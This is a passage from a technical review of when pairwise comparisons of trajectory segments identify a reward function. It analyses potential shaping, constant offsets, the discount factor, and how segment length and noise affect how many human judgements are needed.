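| 9 | 88% | 80% |
| 10 | 50% | 66% |
| 50 | 50% | 73% |
| 51 | 88% | 73% |

Without discounting, comparisons of segments with 3 or 5 transitions reveal the potential, but comparisons of segments with 4 don't reveal it at all. With γ = 0.9, comparisons at every length reveal it, as the derivation requires. Odd lengths reveal it more clearly when segments are short, but as segments get longer, the predictions for odd and even lengths both approach 73%. By then the last state hardly matters, and the remaining gap comes from the potentials of the two starting stops.

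Kim and colleagues use a path matrix that makes such cases easy to check. Each row stands for a segment, each column for a transition, and each entry counts how often the segment uses the transition. Multiplying the matrix by the list of rewards gives the segments' undiscounted returns. For the shuttle, with columns for A→B and B→A, the rows are (1, 1) and (1, 1) at length 2, and (2, 1) and (1, 2) at length 3. Because the rows at length 2 are identical, their returns cannot separate the two rewards, whereas the two returns at length 3 would determine both.

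Comparisons reveal only differences between returns, which leaves one more part of the reward unidentified. Drago and colleagues recall that when a reward is a weighted sum of known features, Boltzmann comparisons determine the weights if the differences between trajectories' feature totals span the whole feature space. When the features are counts of single transitions, segments of equal length can never meet this condition. Each segment's counts add up to n, so the differences between two segments' counts add up to 0, and the comparisons can't detect a constant added to every transition's reward.

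The shuttle illustrates a general rule. If the agent can get from any state to any other, and p is the largest number that divides the length of every loop, then the states fall into p groups that the agent visits in a fixed rotation. The disagreement D can vary only with the position in this rotation, and it must repeat every n steps. D therefore has g degrees of freedom, where g is the greatest common divisor of n and p. One is the constant offset, and the other g − 1 come from potentials that cannot be detected from the comparisons.

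For a train that circles through six stations in one direction (p = 6), comparing segments of 1, 5 or 7 transitions leaves no shaping undetected. Segments of 2 or 4 transitions leave one potential difference undetermined, and segments of 3 leave two. Segments of 6 leave five, because each is one full circuit and all circuits have the same return.

If p is 1, the environment is called aperiodic, and every length identifies the reward up to a constant offset. One state where the agent can stay put is enough, because it creates a loop of length 1. A grid where every move leads to a neighbouring square has p = 2, because if the squares are coloured like a chessboard, each move changes the colour. Comparing clips of even length therefore cannot identify the difference in potential between the two colours. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) gives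 necessary and sufficient conditions for a related problem, recovering a time-independent reward from finite-horizon demonstrations.

The exception never arises in the corridor. From any cell, the agent can go to the goal and stay there, and D repeats every n steps along that path. Since D is 0 at the goal, it is 0 everywhere. So if segments can continue after the agent reaches the goal, undiscounted comparisons at any single length identify the corridor's reward exactly.

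### Segments that all begin in one state

Many laboratories can reset a robot or a simulator before each clip, so all segments begin in the same state s₀. The shifting argument then fails because the data don't include the segment that begins one step later.

Suppose first that the reward may depend on the time step t as well as on the transition. The argument for complete trajectories applies again. Once the agent is in state s after t steps, the disagreement between two rewards over the remaining n − t steps cannot depend on what it does next. This defines a potential for each combination of state and time step, and the hidden changes are exactly those of the form

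R'ₜ(s, a, s') = Rₜ(s, a, s') + γΦₜ₊₁(s') − Φₜ(s), with Φₙ = 0

The potential is zero at step n because no rewards remain that could differ. The shaping terms along a segment telescope to −Φ₀(s₀), which is the same for every segment and so cancels in every comparison.

With n = 1, only Φ₀(s₀) is free, and it shifts the rewards of all first moves equally. With n = 2, every state that the agent can reach in one step has a free potential. In the corridor with γ = 1 and all segments starting in cell 0, an engineer could add 5 to the reward for moving to cell 1 on the first step and subtract 5 from both moves out of cell 1 on the second. No comparison of two-step segments would change. Each extra step adds another layer of intermediate states with free potentials:

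| Segment length | Rewards to determine | Free potentials at intermediate states | Differences between left and right that comparisons reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 6 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 12 | 5 | 6 |
| 4 | 20 | 9 | 10 |
| 5 | 28 | 13 | 14 |

The counts leave out the goal, where the reward is known to be 0. In each row, the number of rewards to determine equals the number of free potentials plus the number of revealed differences, plus one for the shift Φ₀(s₀). Comparisons reveal how much better one action is than the other in each cell at each step, but not how good it is to be in that cell. Cao and colleagues obtain the same kind of count for demonstrations in an endless task. With S states and K actions, there are S × K rewards, and the demonstrator's policy supplies S × (K − 1) independent numbers, which leaves one free number per state.

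Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that demonstrations over a finite horizon leave the same class of potentials undetermined, with the potential again fixed at zero after the last step. Their demonstrator maximises reward plus a bonus for acting randomly. Its demonstrations also leave the reward undetermined wherever its trajectories never go, and each initial state can have its own potential, because demonstrations do not compare one initial state with another.

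Kim and colleagues note that when transitions are deterministic, this kind of demonstrator follows each trajectory with probability proportional to the exponential of its return. The ratio of two trajectories' probabilities therefore determines the difference between their returns, just as the choice probabilities in Boltzmann comparisons do.

When an agent's actions don't affect what happens, trajectory comparisons may reveal reward differences that demonstrations do not. Kim and colleagues describe an environment where the next state is uniformly random whatever the agent does, and one state is worth 10 more than the rest. The demonstrator acts at random, as it would if all states were worth the same, so demonstrations do not reveal the better state. People who compare two trajectories from this environment could still favour the one that passes through the better state.

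Most reward models receive no clock, so they give a transition the same reward whenever it occurs. This can remove all the hidden potentials. In the corridor, four segments of length 2 start in cell 0: two bumps into the wall, a bump followed by a move right, a move right and back, and two moves right. If two clock-free rewards agree on all comparisons of these four segments, the sum of D is the same for each segment. Replacing the second bump with a move right therefore leaves the sum unchanged, so D is the same for the bump and the move to cell 1. It follows from the other two segments that D also has this value for both moves out of cell 1, so only a constant offset is left.

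The same reasoning works at every length in the corridor, because an agent can use up spare moves at the wall. Longer segments now help by reaching more of the eight moves available before the goal. Segments of length 1 reach two of them, length 2 four, and length 4 all eight. In a segment of length 5, the agent can walk to the goal and wait there for one step. The reward for that last step is known to be 0, which also determines the offset.

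This is consistent with Theorem 3.9. At any finite length, the boundary term at the last state reveals an ordinary potential if segments can end in states with different potentials, but infinite trajectories with γ below 1 have no such term. A common start can therefore allow full identification at every finite length above some minimum, yet reveal no potential when the trajectories are complete.

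In other tasks the agent can meet each state at only one time step. This happens when the state includes the number of moves left, as Pardo and colleagues recommend for tasks with a real time limit, or in text generation, where the state contains everything written so far. An ordinary potential can then vary freely from step to step, so comparisons still cannot reveal the step-dependent potentials, even though the reward model does not take the time step as a separate input.

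Changing where segments start can fix the potentials even when segment length stays the same. If the corridor has a limit of five moves and the state includes the number of moves left, comparisons of complete five-move episodes from cell 0 leave the 13 potentials in the table free. Suppose segments still have length five but can also begin partway through an episode and continue, with rewards of 0, after time is up. The transition five steps after any move then falls after the end, where D is 0, so the shifting equation gives D(e₀) = c(1 − γ) for every move. A segment that begins with the last move contains only that move's disagreement, which must therefore equal c. When γ is above 0, both equations can hold only if c is 0, which fixes all 13 potentials.

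### Which uses suffer from the ambiguity

Hidden shaping does not prevent finding an optimal policy in the same environment. Skalse and colleagues conclude that Boltzmann comparisons of either complete trajectories or segments contain enough information to find one. Comparisons of complete trajectories do not determine the rewards of unreachable transitions, but this does not matter as long as the agent starts where the compared trajectories started.

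Predicting other choices requires knowing more about the reward. Comparisons of complete corridor episodes from cell 0 cannot distinguish the plain reward from the one shaped with V∗, although the two imply very different choices between short clips.

Some researchers want to interpret the reward itself. Kim and colleagues mention models of investors, farmers, doctors and animals, which are used to learn what drives their decisions. An undetermined potential is a problem for such work, because the choice of potential determines whether the model represents someone as valuing a state in itself or only as a step towards something else.

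When the environment's dynamics change, the effect of shaping on optimal policies depends on whether the reward model takes the next state as an input. Shaping that uses the actual next state, as in γΦ(s') − Φ(s), does not change the optimal policies under any dynamics, provided that the discount and the terminal states stay the same. But many models score only the state and the action. Such a model has to use the expected potential of the next state, which is correct only for the old dynamics, so the shaping can change which policies are optimal under the new ones.

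Suppose that a model has learned a score for each cell and action that equals the corridor's reward shaped with V∗. Every move to the right then scores 0, and a move to the left from cell 2 scores −2. If the effects of the two actions are later swapped in cell 2, the agent should choose "left" there under the plain reward, to reach cell 3. But under the learned scores "left" still scores −2, while "right" scores 0 and takes the agent back to cell 1. The agent can move between cells 1 and 2 forever with a return of 0, which beats the −2 it would get for going to the goal.

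A model that scores pairs of neighbouring cells, regardless of the action, would still lead the agent to the goal. A table with a separate entry for each cell, action and next cell would have no information about "left" leading from cell 2 to cell 3, because that transition used to be impossible. Similarly, even comparisons of all possible segments in the old corridor don't constrain the reward for using a new door between cell 0 and the goal.

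Skalse and colleagues prove a more negative result for demonstrations. The policies they consider depend on each action's expected reward, so a learner can raise the reward for one possible next state and lower it for another without changing the policy. If the transition probabilities then change, the expected reward of the affected actions can take any value. Trajectory comparisons avoid this problem for the transitions they contain, because the person judging them sees which next state occurred.

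Changing the discount also causes trouble, because a potential that cancels under one discount generally doesn't cancel under another. But a learner can use this difference to help identify the reward. Cao and colleagues show that a learner can recover a reward up to a constant from demonstrations under two different discounts, or in two sufficiently different environments. Skalse and colleagues suggest pooling data from several environments, and prove that combining two sources always reduces the ambiguity if neither source provides all the information in the other. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* pools feedback from different maps and starting lanes in a small simulated task. The feedback consists of trajectory comparisons, a demonstration, and comparisons of how often different behaviours visit each state.

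Restricting the reward model can also remove potentials, but it requires an assumption about what people care about. If the corridor's reward may depend only on the current cell, shaping must add the same amount to both moves out of that cell, so the two neighbouring cells must have equal potentials. At cell 0 this makes Φ(0) equal to Φ(1), and applying it to the other cells makes every potential equal to the goal's, which is 0. No shaping is left to go undetected, even when the comparisons use only complete episodes from a single start. But if people do care about which way the agent moves, a model restricted to the current cell cannot represent their reward, even with unlimited data.

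## What order alone identifies, and the problem of constant offsets

Unlimited comparisons under Boltzmann choice reveal a potential at almost any segment length, but only because the frequency of mistakes shows how far apart two returns are. Someone who never makes mistakes picks the better segment every time, whether its return is higher by 1 or by 100.

Mistakes reveal how much better one segment is only if their frequency depends on the size of the difference. If a person picks the better segment 90% of the time regardless of that size, enough repetitions will reveal which segment is better, but not by how much. Knox and colleagues consider it undesirable for a method to rely on people erring in exactly the Boltzmann pattern, which is one reason they also study noiseless comparisons.

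### When shaping changes an order

Shaping adds the pairwise boundary term to the difference between two segments' returns. A noiseless judge responds only to the sign of the result. Its preference therefore changes only if the boundary term breaks a tie, creates one by cancelling the difference, or reverses the difference's sign.

In the corridor, the segments 2→3→4 and 3→4→4 have plain returns of −2 and −1, so a noiseless judge prefers the second. Shaping with Φ = V∗ makes both returns 0, and the judge becomes indifferent. Shaping with half that potential gives returns of −1 and −0.5. A noiseless judge then picks the second segment, just as under the plain reward, but under Boltzmann choice the probability of picking the first rises from 27% under the plain reward to 38%.

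Ties are far more sensitive, since any non-zero boundary term breaks them. Every move in the corridor has the same reward, so many two-step segments tie, and with γ = 1 every potential other than zero breaks at least one of these ties. Using ties this way requires a judge who can recognise exact equality, which is hard for a person watching video clips.

In a task with less regular rewards, segments that start or end in different states may never tie. Let δ be the smallest non-zero difference between the returns of two n-step segments. The pairwise boundary term is at most (1 + γⁿ) times the range of the potential (its highest value minus its lowest). A potential with a range below δ/(1 + γⁿ) therefore never changes the order, so noiseless comparisons of n-step segments cannot reveal the potential.

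### What the order of all segments determines

Skalse and colleagues give bounds on which reward changes go undetected in the most generous case, where a noiseless judge ranks all possible segments of every length. According to their Theorem 3.10, this ranking never determines the scale of the rewards, because multiplying them all by the same positive number preserves every order. On possible transitions, a change can go undetected only if it keeps the ranking of single rewards and leaves the same rewards at zero. Any other change would alter a comparison between two single transitions, or between a single transition and the empty segment. Shaping can therefore go undetected only if it meets this condition.

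Within these bounds, how much of the reward the order leaves undetermined depends on the environment. Suppose there is one state with two actions, which pay 1 and 1 + γ. Taking the better-paid action once then ties with taking the other one twice. Only rescaling the rewards preserves this tie, so the order determines the reward up to scale. If instead the agent earns a positive reward on its first step and nothing afterwards, every segment that includes the first step ranks above every segment that does not, whether the reward is 1 or 1,000.

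The one-state example shows how longer segments can help. Comparing single transitions gives only the order of the rewards. Comparing sums over longer segments also weighs one large reward against several small ones, which limits the ratio between them.

Comparisons can also narrow down the size of rewards when all segments have the same length. Suppose a machine has three buttons that give rewards of 0, 3 and 10, and a judge compares sequences of n presses without discounting. The scale and offset of the rewards stay unknown, so the learner sets the lowest reward to 0 and the highest to 10. With n = 1, the judge reveals only that the middle reward lies between these two. With n = 4, the judge prefers four presses of the middle button, which total 12, to one press of the top button and three of the bottom one, which total 10. The middle reward must therefore exceed 2.5. The judge also prefers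 that second sequence to three middle presses and one bottom press, which total 9, so the middle reward must be below 10/3, or about 3.33.

| Presses per segment | What the order reveals about the middle reward |
|---|---|
| 1 | between 0 and 10 |
| 2 | between 0 and 5 |
| 3 | between 0 and 3.33 |
| 4 | between 2.5 and 3.33 |
| 7 | between 2.86 and 3.33 |
| 10 | exactly 3 |

At length 10, ten middle presses give exactly the same total reward as three top presses and seven bottom ones. In general, comparing segments of length n shows whether the middle reward is above, below or equal to each fraction of the range with a denominator of at most n.

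In a related result, *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* proves that if judges use the bootstrapped return, the order of all segments determines the reward up to scale and a constant offset. The proof compares segments that end in the same state, so the value expected afterwards cancels, and lets their length grow without limit. In Knox and colleagues' simulations with noiseless partial-return labels, longer segments also led to near-optimal policies more often.

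### Risky actions

Longer segments do not help if the missing information concerns the value of a gamble. Knox and colleagues use such a case in one of their two proofs that noiseless comparisons of partial returns can fail to identify the optimal policies (Theorem 3.2). An agent chooses once between a safe action with a reward of 0 and a risky action with a reward of either 11 or −10, each equally likely, and then the episode ends.

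The risky action has an average reward of 0.5, so it is the better choice. If the reward for winning were 9 instead of 11, the average would be −0.5 and the safe action would be better. But in both cases a noiseless judge who compares outcomes ranks winning above the safe result and the safe result above losing, so no number of the judge's answers can reveal which action is better.

The two rewards are not shaping-equivalent. All three outcomes lead to terminal states, where the potential is 0, so shaping can only shift their rewards by the same amount, which depends on the starting state's potential. The order of the outcomes therefore can't distinguish between two rewards that differ in a way that matters for the policy, while Boltzmann comparisons of the same outcomes would leave only harmless shaping undetermined.

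Theorem 3.11 of Skalse and colleagues is relevant here because each outcome is also a complete episode. It shows that the noiseless order of complete trajectories from the initial states can never reveal shaping with equal potential in every initial state, the scale of the rewards, or the rewards of unreachable transitions. This list is a minimum. Skalse and colleagues note that other changes can go undetected in some environments, and changing the win from 11 to 9 is an example.

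Boltzmann choice solves the problem in principle, but the learner may need many answers. With β = 1, a person would choose the safe result over a win of 11 about once in 60,000 comparisons, and over a win of 9 about once in 8,000. To distinguish the two rewards using this pair, the learner would have to measure how often very rare mistakes occur.

Asking people about the gamble itself is more direct. Theorem 3.12 shows that noiseless choices between lotteries, meaning probability distributions over complete trajectories, determine the reward up to the three changes that Theorem 3.11 lists. The proof uses von Neumann and Morgenstern's result that someone's choices between lotteries determine how much they value each outcome, up to scale and a constant. In the example, the learner can vary the probability of winning until the judge is indifferent between the lottery and the safe result. This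 happens at about 48% if a win is worth 11 and at about 53% if it is worth 9.

The agent could never produce a lottery with a 48% chance of winning and a 52% chance of losing, because its risky action always gives even odds. Skalse and Abate point out that the result relies on such hypothetical lotteries. They describe two reward functions that differ by more than shaping and scale, yet rank all policies identically whatever the transition probabilities are. Both functions are zero except for one action in one state. For that action, one function gives 1 if the agent stays in the state and 0.5 if it moves on, and the other does the reverse. Both therefore give the action a positive average reward in any environment.

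People can also make the "fractional" comparisons of single outcomes that *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* allows, stating that one trajectory is worth at least a given fraction of another. These answers directly bound the ratio of the two returns, but they only make sense if the person has a clear idea of what a return of zero means.

Knox and colleagues tested learning with risky outcomes in simulation. Their agent moved on 5-by-5 grids, with a reward of −1 for each ordinary move. Each grid had one safe exit with a reward of 50 and one, two or seven risky exits, each giving either a high or a low reward with equal probability. For each grid, they generated 3,000 comparisons of three-step segments, labelled by either a noiseless or a Boltzmann judge. The table gives the number of grids, out of ten, where the learned reward led to near-optimal behaviour.

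| Risky exit pays | Average | Partial return, noiseless labels | Partial return, Boltzmann labels | Regret, either kind of label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or −50 | −24.5 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 1,000 or −50 | 475 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 100 or −1 | 49.5 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 100 or −1,000 | −450 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

The pattern for noiseless labels fits the theory. When the risky exit gives a reward of 1 or −50, the safe exit beats both outcomes, so the order of the rewards is enough to identify the best choice. In the other three conditions, the safe reward lies between the two risky ones, so their order doesn't determine the best choice. This matters little in the condition where the risky exit averages 49.5 and the safe exit gives 50.

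Boltzmann labels fixed the partial-return model's failure in only one of the two difficult conditions. The payments there differ by at least 50, and a Boltzmann judge with β = 1 essentially never errs over a difference that large. The labels therefore give little more than the order of the exits, and mistakes about the gamble itself probably contributed little to the success in the last row.

The regret model succeeds because it scores the decision instead of the outcome. If the risky action is the better choice, taking it has zero regret whether it wins or loses, so a noiseless judge always prefers it to the safe action.

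### A detour for every segment length

The problem also arises in deterministic tasks. For their other proof of Theorem 3.2, Knox and colleagues construct one such task for each segment length. Suppose an agent at a junction can leave at once for a penalty of 10 or take a side road to an exit that adds no penalty. The side road passes through n further places, so it takes n + 1 moves, and each move, including any move back, carries a penalty of x.

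No segment of length n covers the whole side road from the junction. If n moves subtract less than 10 in total, every segment without the penalty ranks above every segment with it, and within each group fewer moves are better. The order is therefore the same for every positive x below 10/n. But the side road is the best choice only if all n + 1 moves subtract less than 10 in total, so x must be below 10/(n + 1).

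| Segment length | Moves on the side road | Side road is best if a move costs less than | Order stays the same if a move costs less than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 5.00 | 10.00 |
| 2 | 3 | 3.33 | 5.00 |
| 3 | 4 | 2.50 | 3.33 |
| 10 | 11 | 0.91 | 1.00 |

With segments of length 2, for example, noiseless comparisons cannot distinguish a reward of −3 per move from a reward of −4. The three-move side road totals −9 in the first case, which is better than taking the penalty, and −12 in the second, which is worse.

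No single segment length works for every task, because a task can always have a longer side road. For a given side road, segments one step longer are enough to determine the right decision, because the judge can then compare the whole route with the penalty. The range of costs that leads to the wrong decision shrinks quickly as n grows, from a width of 5 at length 1 to 0.09 at length 10.

Boltzmann noise does not always remove this ambiguity either. If segments have length 1 and the penalty is 4 per move and 10 for leaving at once, repeated answers reveal that a move is 6 better than leaving. Penalties of 7 and 13 would fit these answers equally well, but the side road would then have a total penalty of 14, so the agent should leave and take the penalty of 13. The two rewards differ by a constant offset of 3 on every transition before the end.

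### Why an offset cancels and why it matters

Adding a constant c to every reward raises the undiscounted return of each n-step segment by nc. The increase cancels when two segments of equal length are compared, so neither longer segments nor more such comparisons help identify c. The same holds if the judge discounts, because both returns then rise by c(1 + γ + … + γⁿ⁻¹).

Adding a constant to the reward can drastically change the agent's behaviour. If an engineer adds 2 to the reward for every move in the corridor, each move gives a reward of 1 instead of −1, and the agent does best by never reaching the goal. Yet both reward functions predict the same choice between any two segments of equal length, provided that neither continues past the end of an episode.

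An offset differs from shaping with a constant potential in tasks that end. Shaping with the potential k in every non-terminal state changes the return of every complete episode by −k, while an undiscounted offset changes it by c times the number of moves. In an endless task with a discount below 1, the two coincide, and the offset is harmless.

Knox and colleagues note that an offset is also harmless if all trajectories from any given state have the same length. They suggest this may partly explain why researchers, including Christiano and colleagues, often give every episode the same fixed number of steps. Other researchers select one of the equally good rewards by normalising the learned reward, limiting its range or penalising large parameters. These choices make the fitting problem well defined, but they also affect which episode lengths earn the agent the most reward. In the corridor,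 shifting the average reward to zero would turn every −1 into 0, and the agent would have no reason to go to the goal.

### Fixing the reward after the end at zero

Knox and colleagues propose fixing the reward at 0 for at least one kind of transition and including that kind in the data. They choose the transitions after an episode ends. A segment can then reach the terminal state early and stay there for its remaining steps.

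In the corridor, the segment 2→3→4 contains two moves, while 3→4→4 contains one move and one step of waiting at the goal. An offset of c on every move raises their returns by 2c and c, so it no longer cancels. Under Boltzmann choice, we can calculate the penalty for a move exactly from the log-odds of this comparison. If a noiseless judge prefers the second segment, we learn only that moves are penalized. That is enough in the corridor, where every move has the same penalty, but it would not settle the choice at the junction.

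The remedy assumes that people also value the time after the end at 0. Knox and colleagues doubt that this always holds, since finishing one task may free the agent for another. If someone judging the corridor thinks each free step is worth 3, the fitted reward will be −4 per move instead of −1. Whether −4 is a mistake depends on whether the agent has something else to do. In either case, the engineer assumed the value of 0 rather than inferring it from the comparisons.

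Human judgements show how much such segments can matter. Knox and colleagues taught people the rules of a delivery game on a 10-by-10 grid. The episode ends with a reward of 50 for reaching the destination or −50 for hitting a sheep, and most moves give −1 or −2. In the filtered dataset, 50 people made 1,812 judgements of three-step segments.

The team collected the data in two rounds. In the first round's 1,437 judgements, the two segments in each pair always had the same number of moves before the end. The researchers fitted a reward to this data, computed the best policy for it and scored that policy on a scale where random behaviour gets 0 and optimal behaviour gets 1. The partial-return model scored −12.7 and the regret model 0.999. One would expect a score that far below random from an agent that avoids the end of the episode and keeps accumulating penalties for its moves.

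The second round added segments that end early. The researchers took segments that reached a terminal state, removed one or two moves from the beginning and added the same number of steps after the end. They also added pairs in which only one segment reached a terminal state. With all the data, both models led to near-optimal behaviour. When they removed only the pairs with early endings, the scores were again −12.7 and 0.999, so leaving out those pairs was enough to cause the failure. These scores come from one task, but in simulations on 100 random grids, the partial-return model also did worse without early endings, while the regret model seemed unaffected. An offset that changes which actions are best also changes their regret, so comparisons based on regret can reveal it.

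The partial-return model seems to fail for reasons beyond people not judging by partial return. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, experimenters trained people to calculate partial returns and judge by them. The trained group's answers fitted the partial-return model significantly better than an untrained group's, but the rewards learned from the trained group's answers still performed comparatively poorly.

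### The discount factor

Comparisons between segments of length 1 also leave the discount factor γ undetermined, even under Boltzmann choice. The partial return of such a segment is a single reward, and discounting only affects later rewards.

Suppose an agent can either take a reward of 5 and finish, or make a move with reward 0 and then receive 8. The second plan is better if 8γ exceeds 5, which means γ is above 0.625. A learner who knows all three rewards still cannot choose between the plans without knowing γ. With segments of length 2, the judge can compare the plans directly. Under Boltzmann choice with β = 1, the judge prefers the second plan in 90% of comparisons if γ is 0.9 and in 65% if γ is 0.7, so the learner can work out γ from the frequency. A noiseless judge picks the second plan every time in both cases, so the learner can infer only that γ is above 0.625.

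Skalse and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that the learner knows γ. In practice, someone has to choose its value. In *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) call this choice arbitrary when segments have length 1, although it often changes which policies are optimal.

Longer segments may not reveal a single γ either. Knox and colleagues (2022) cite research in psychology and economics showing that people typically do not discount at a constant rate per step. They suspect that learning works best if the algorithm discounts the way the person who judged the segments did, but regard this as speculation until someone studies it properly.

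## What a limited number of comparisons reveals as segments lengthen

With unlimited answers under Boltzmann choice, one can identify a potential from 50-step segments just as one can from single transitions, except in special cases such as the shuttle. But real datasets are small. Christiano and colleagues trained simulated robots on 700 human answers per task, and Knox and colleagues had 1,812 judgements after filtering. With so few answers, a potential can be undetectable in practice, and longer segments usually make it harder to detect.

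### Boundary terms stop growing, reward differences do not

With γ = 1, the pairwise boundary term is the difference between two changes in potential, one per segment. Neither change can exceed the range of the potential, so the term is at most twice that range, however long the segments are.

The difference between the two plain partial returns has no such limit. If one agent earns d more than the other at every step, the difference is nd after n steps. If the differences at each step are unrelated and average zero, the size of the total typically grows with √n, as in a random walk.

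Segment length matters even when the judge is noiseless. Suppose the reward differences between two segments are unrelated from step to step, with a standard deviation of 1, and the boundary term favours the second segment by 1. Shaping then reverses the order of about 34% of pairs at length 1, 8% at length 25 and 4% at length 100. If the first segment's reward is instead exactly 0.2 higher at every step, shaping reverses no pair longer than five steps.

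### How much one answer reveals

Under Boltzmann choice, any pair with a non-zero boundary term reveals something about the potential, but the learner has to estimate the log-odds from a finite number of answers. If the first segment wins with probability p and the learner collects M answers, the standard error of the estimated log-odds is roughly

1/√(M × p(1 − p))

The information in one answer is therefore proportional to p(1 − p). With β = 1, p(1 − p) is 0.25 when the two scores are equal, 0.105 when they differ by 2, 0.007 when they differ by 5 and 0.00005 when they differ by 10. At a gap of 5, the better segment wins 99.3% of the time, so the learner needs many comparisons to see enough exceptions to tell whether the gap is 5 or 6.

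The table gives the number of answers needed to measure a fixed shift in the log-odds with a standard error of 0.5. In the steady case, one agent earns 0.2 more per step. In the unrelated case, the differences at each step have a standard deviation of 1, and the learner pools answers about many pairs with the same boundary term. The number of viewed steps includes both segments of every pair. The calculation assumes that the learner already knows the plain rewards; estimating them together with the shift would take more answers.

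| Segment length | Steady gap: answers | Steady gap: viewed steps | Unrelated steps: answers | Unrelated steps: viewed steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 32 | 19 | 39 |
| 10 | 38 | 760 | 36 | 730 |
| 25 | 600 | 30,000 | 53 | 2,700 |
| 50 | 88,000 | 8.8 million | 73 | 7,300 |

If the gap between two segments is steady from step to step, the number of comparisons needed grows exponentially with segment length. If the gaps at different steps are unrelated, it grows far more slowly, because some pairs of long segments still end up nearly tied by chance. The share of near-ties falls roughly as 1/√n, where n is the segment length, so the number of comparisons needed grows as √n and the total number of steps viewed grows as n√n.

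With discounting, a steady gap of d per step adds up to at most d/(1 − γ), which is 2 for d = 0.2 and γ = 0.9. The learner then needs at most about 38 answers at any segment length, and the potential of the first state keeps its full weight. With the same d and γ = 0.99, the limit is 20, which is too high to help.

If 10% of answers are random, as Christiano and colleagues assume, the informative exceptions are hard to tell from careless answers, and at a gap of 5 the learner needs about 5,900 answers instead of 600. It is unclear how common careless answers are. Knox and colleagues allowed for random answers in their models of human judgements and found that the predictions did not improve, but their segments had only three steps.

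A learner can avoid much of this loss by pairing segments with nearly equal partial returns, which keeps p(1 − p) close to 0.25 at any length, but it needs a fairly good estimate of the rewards to find such pairs. Christiano and colleagues used a loosely similar method. They trained several reward predictors, drew ten times as many candidate pairs as they needed and kept those on which the predictors disagreed most. This selected pairs for uncertainty about the reward rather than for nearly equal returns, and in some tasks it made the results worse.

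### Very short segments can hide a potential too

The table holds the boundary term fixed, but an agent needs time to move between states with different potentials. V∗ changes by at most 1 in one step along the corridor, although its range is 4.

Suppose the potential rises by a small amount k per cell along a long road, and one agent drives towards the goal while another drives away from it. After n steps, their changes in potential differ by 2nk, so the information one comparison gives about k is proportional to (2n)² × p(1 − p), where p is the probability of choosing the first agent's segment. If the plain returns are equal, this grows with n², so longer segments give more information even per step viewed.

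If the second agent also wastes fuel worth 0.2 per step and the learner knows this amount, the information per answer is about 1 at length 1 and rises to 44 at length 12. It then falls to 17 at length 25 and 0.5 at length 50, which is less than for a single step. Information per viewed step is highest at length 8. Once the agents reach the ends of the road, the boundary term stops growing, but further wasted fuel keeps widening the gap.

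The segment length that best reveals a potential depends on how quickly the agent moves through the potential compared with how quickly the reward difference builds up, so the shortest segments are not always best.

### Ratings, sums and the cost of a yes-or-no answer

*Reinforcement Learning with Segment Feedback* (Du, Winnicki and colleagues, 2025) separates two reasons why long segments could be uninformative: the learner sees only a total, and the answer is only a yes or a no. The paper divides each episode of H steps into m equal segments of n = H/m steps. In one version, the learner receives a thumbs up or down for each segment, and the probability of a thumbs up is the logistic function of the segment's total reward. In the other, it receives the total itself, with random noise added at every step.

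They measure how much expected return the learner loses over all its episodes compared with the best policy. They call this total regret, though it is a different quantity from the regret of a segment. With thumbs up or down, their bound on the loss contains the factor

exp(Hr/2m) = exp(nr/2)

where r is the largest possible reward per step. They also prove that no algorithm can avoid a factor of nearly this size in the worst case. The reason is the one behind the table above. A segment with a large total x gets a thumbs up almost every time, and the standard error of an estimate grows with 1/√(p(1 − p)), which is close to exp(x/2) when x is large.

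Du and colleagues also ran simulations on a task with 9 states and 5 actions, using 100-step episodes and r = 0.5. They tried between 1 and 100 segments per episode and averaged 20 runs of 30,000 episodes each. The loss rose steeply as they reduced the number of segments per episode from 20 to one, a range over which the factor in the bound grows from 3.5 to about 70 billion.

When the learner receives totals, the number of segments hardly matters. The upper and lower bounds depend on m only through logarithms, and the loss in the simulations rose only slightly with segment length. Shorter segments supply more readings, but each reading covers less of the episode, and the learner needs the expected total for the whole episode to choose a policy. For example, if each step adds noise with a standard deviation of 1, a single reading of a 100-step total has an error of 10. Ten readings of 10-step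 totals have an error of √10 each, so their sum also has an error of 10.

This cancellation does not carry over to potentials. A boundary term of 1 stays the same size as the segment lengthens, while the noise in the total grows with √n. Even a learner that knows all the plain rewards needs about 4n readings to measure the term with a standard error of 0.5, or about 40 readings at length 10 and 200 at length 50. Receiving totals keeps the amount of data needed from growing exponentially with segment length, but a potential still becomes harder to measure in longer segments.

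In *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Reward Feedback under Linear Function Approximation*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) extend both results to tasks with too many states to list, where the reward is a weighted sum of known features. The exponential factor for thumbs up or down is the same, and the bounds for totals again depend on m only through logarithms. They also let the learner decide where to cut each episode. Their bound is lowest when the segments are equally long, because lengthening one segment raises the bound more than shortening another lowers it. With r = 0.5, for instance, the sum of 1/p(1 − p) at the largest possible totals is about 300 for two 10-step segments, but about 1,800 for one of 5 steps and one of 15.

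The exponential factor applies to ratings of single segments but does not always apply to pairwise comparisons. Suppose two 100-step segments have totals of 50 and 49. A person rating them separately would give both a thumbs up almost every time, but under Boltzmann choice would prefer the better one in 73% of direct comparisons, because the shared part of the totals cancels. The number of comparisons needed grows exponentially only when the difference between the segments' totals keeps growing with length, as it does when one agent is steadily better.

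### Longer segments help when the number of answers is fixed

Experiments on segment length seem to conflict because researchers hold different things fixed. Many fix the number of comparisons, so longer segments also show the judge more behaviour.

Knox and colleagues tested segment lengths from 1 to 20 in 30 randomly generated grid tasks. Each segment started in a random non-terminal state and continued with random actions. For each length, they created datasets of 3 to 3,000 comparisons, had a simulated judge label them, and fitted a reward using the same preference model as the judge. They counted the tasks in which the learned reward led to near-optimal behaviour.

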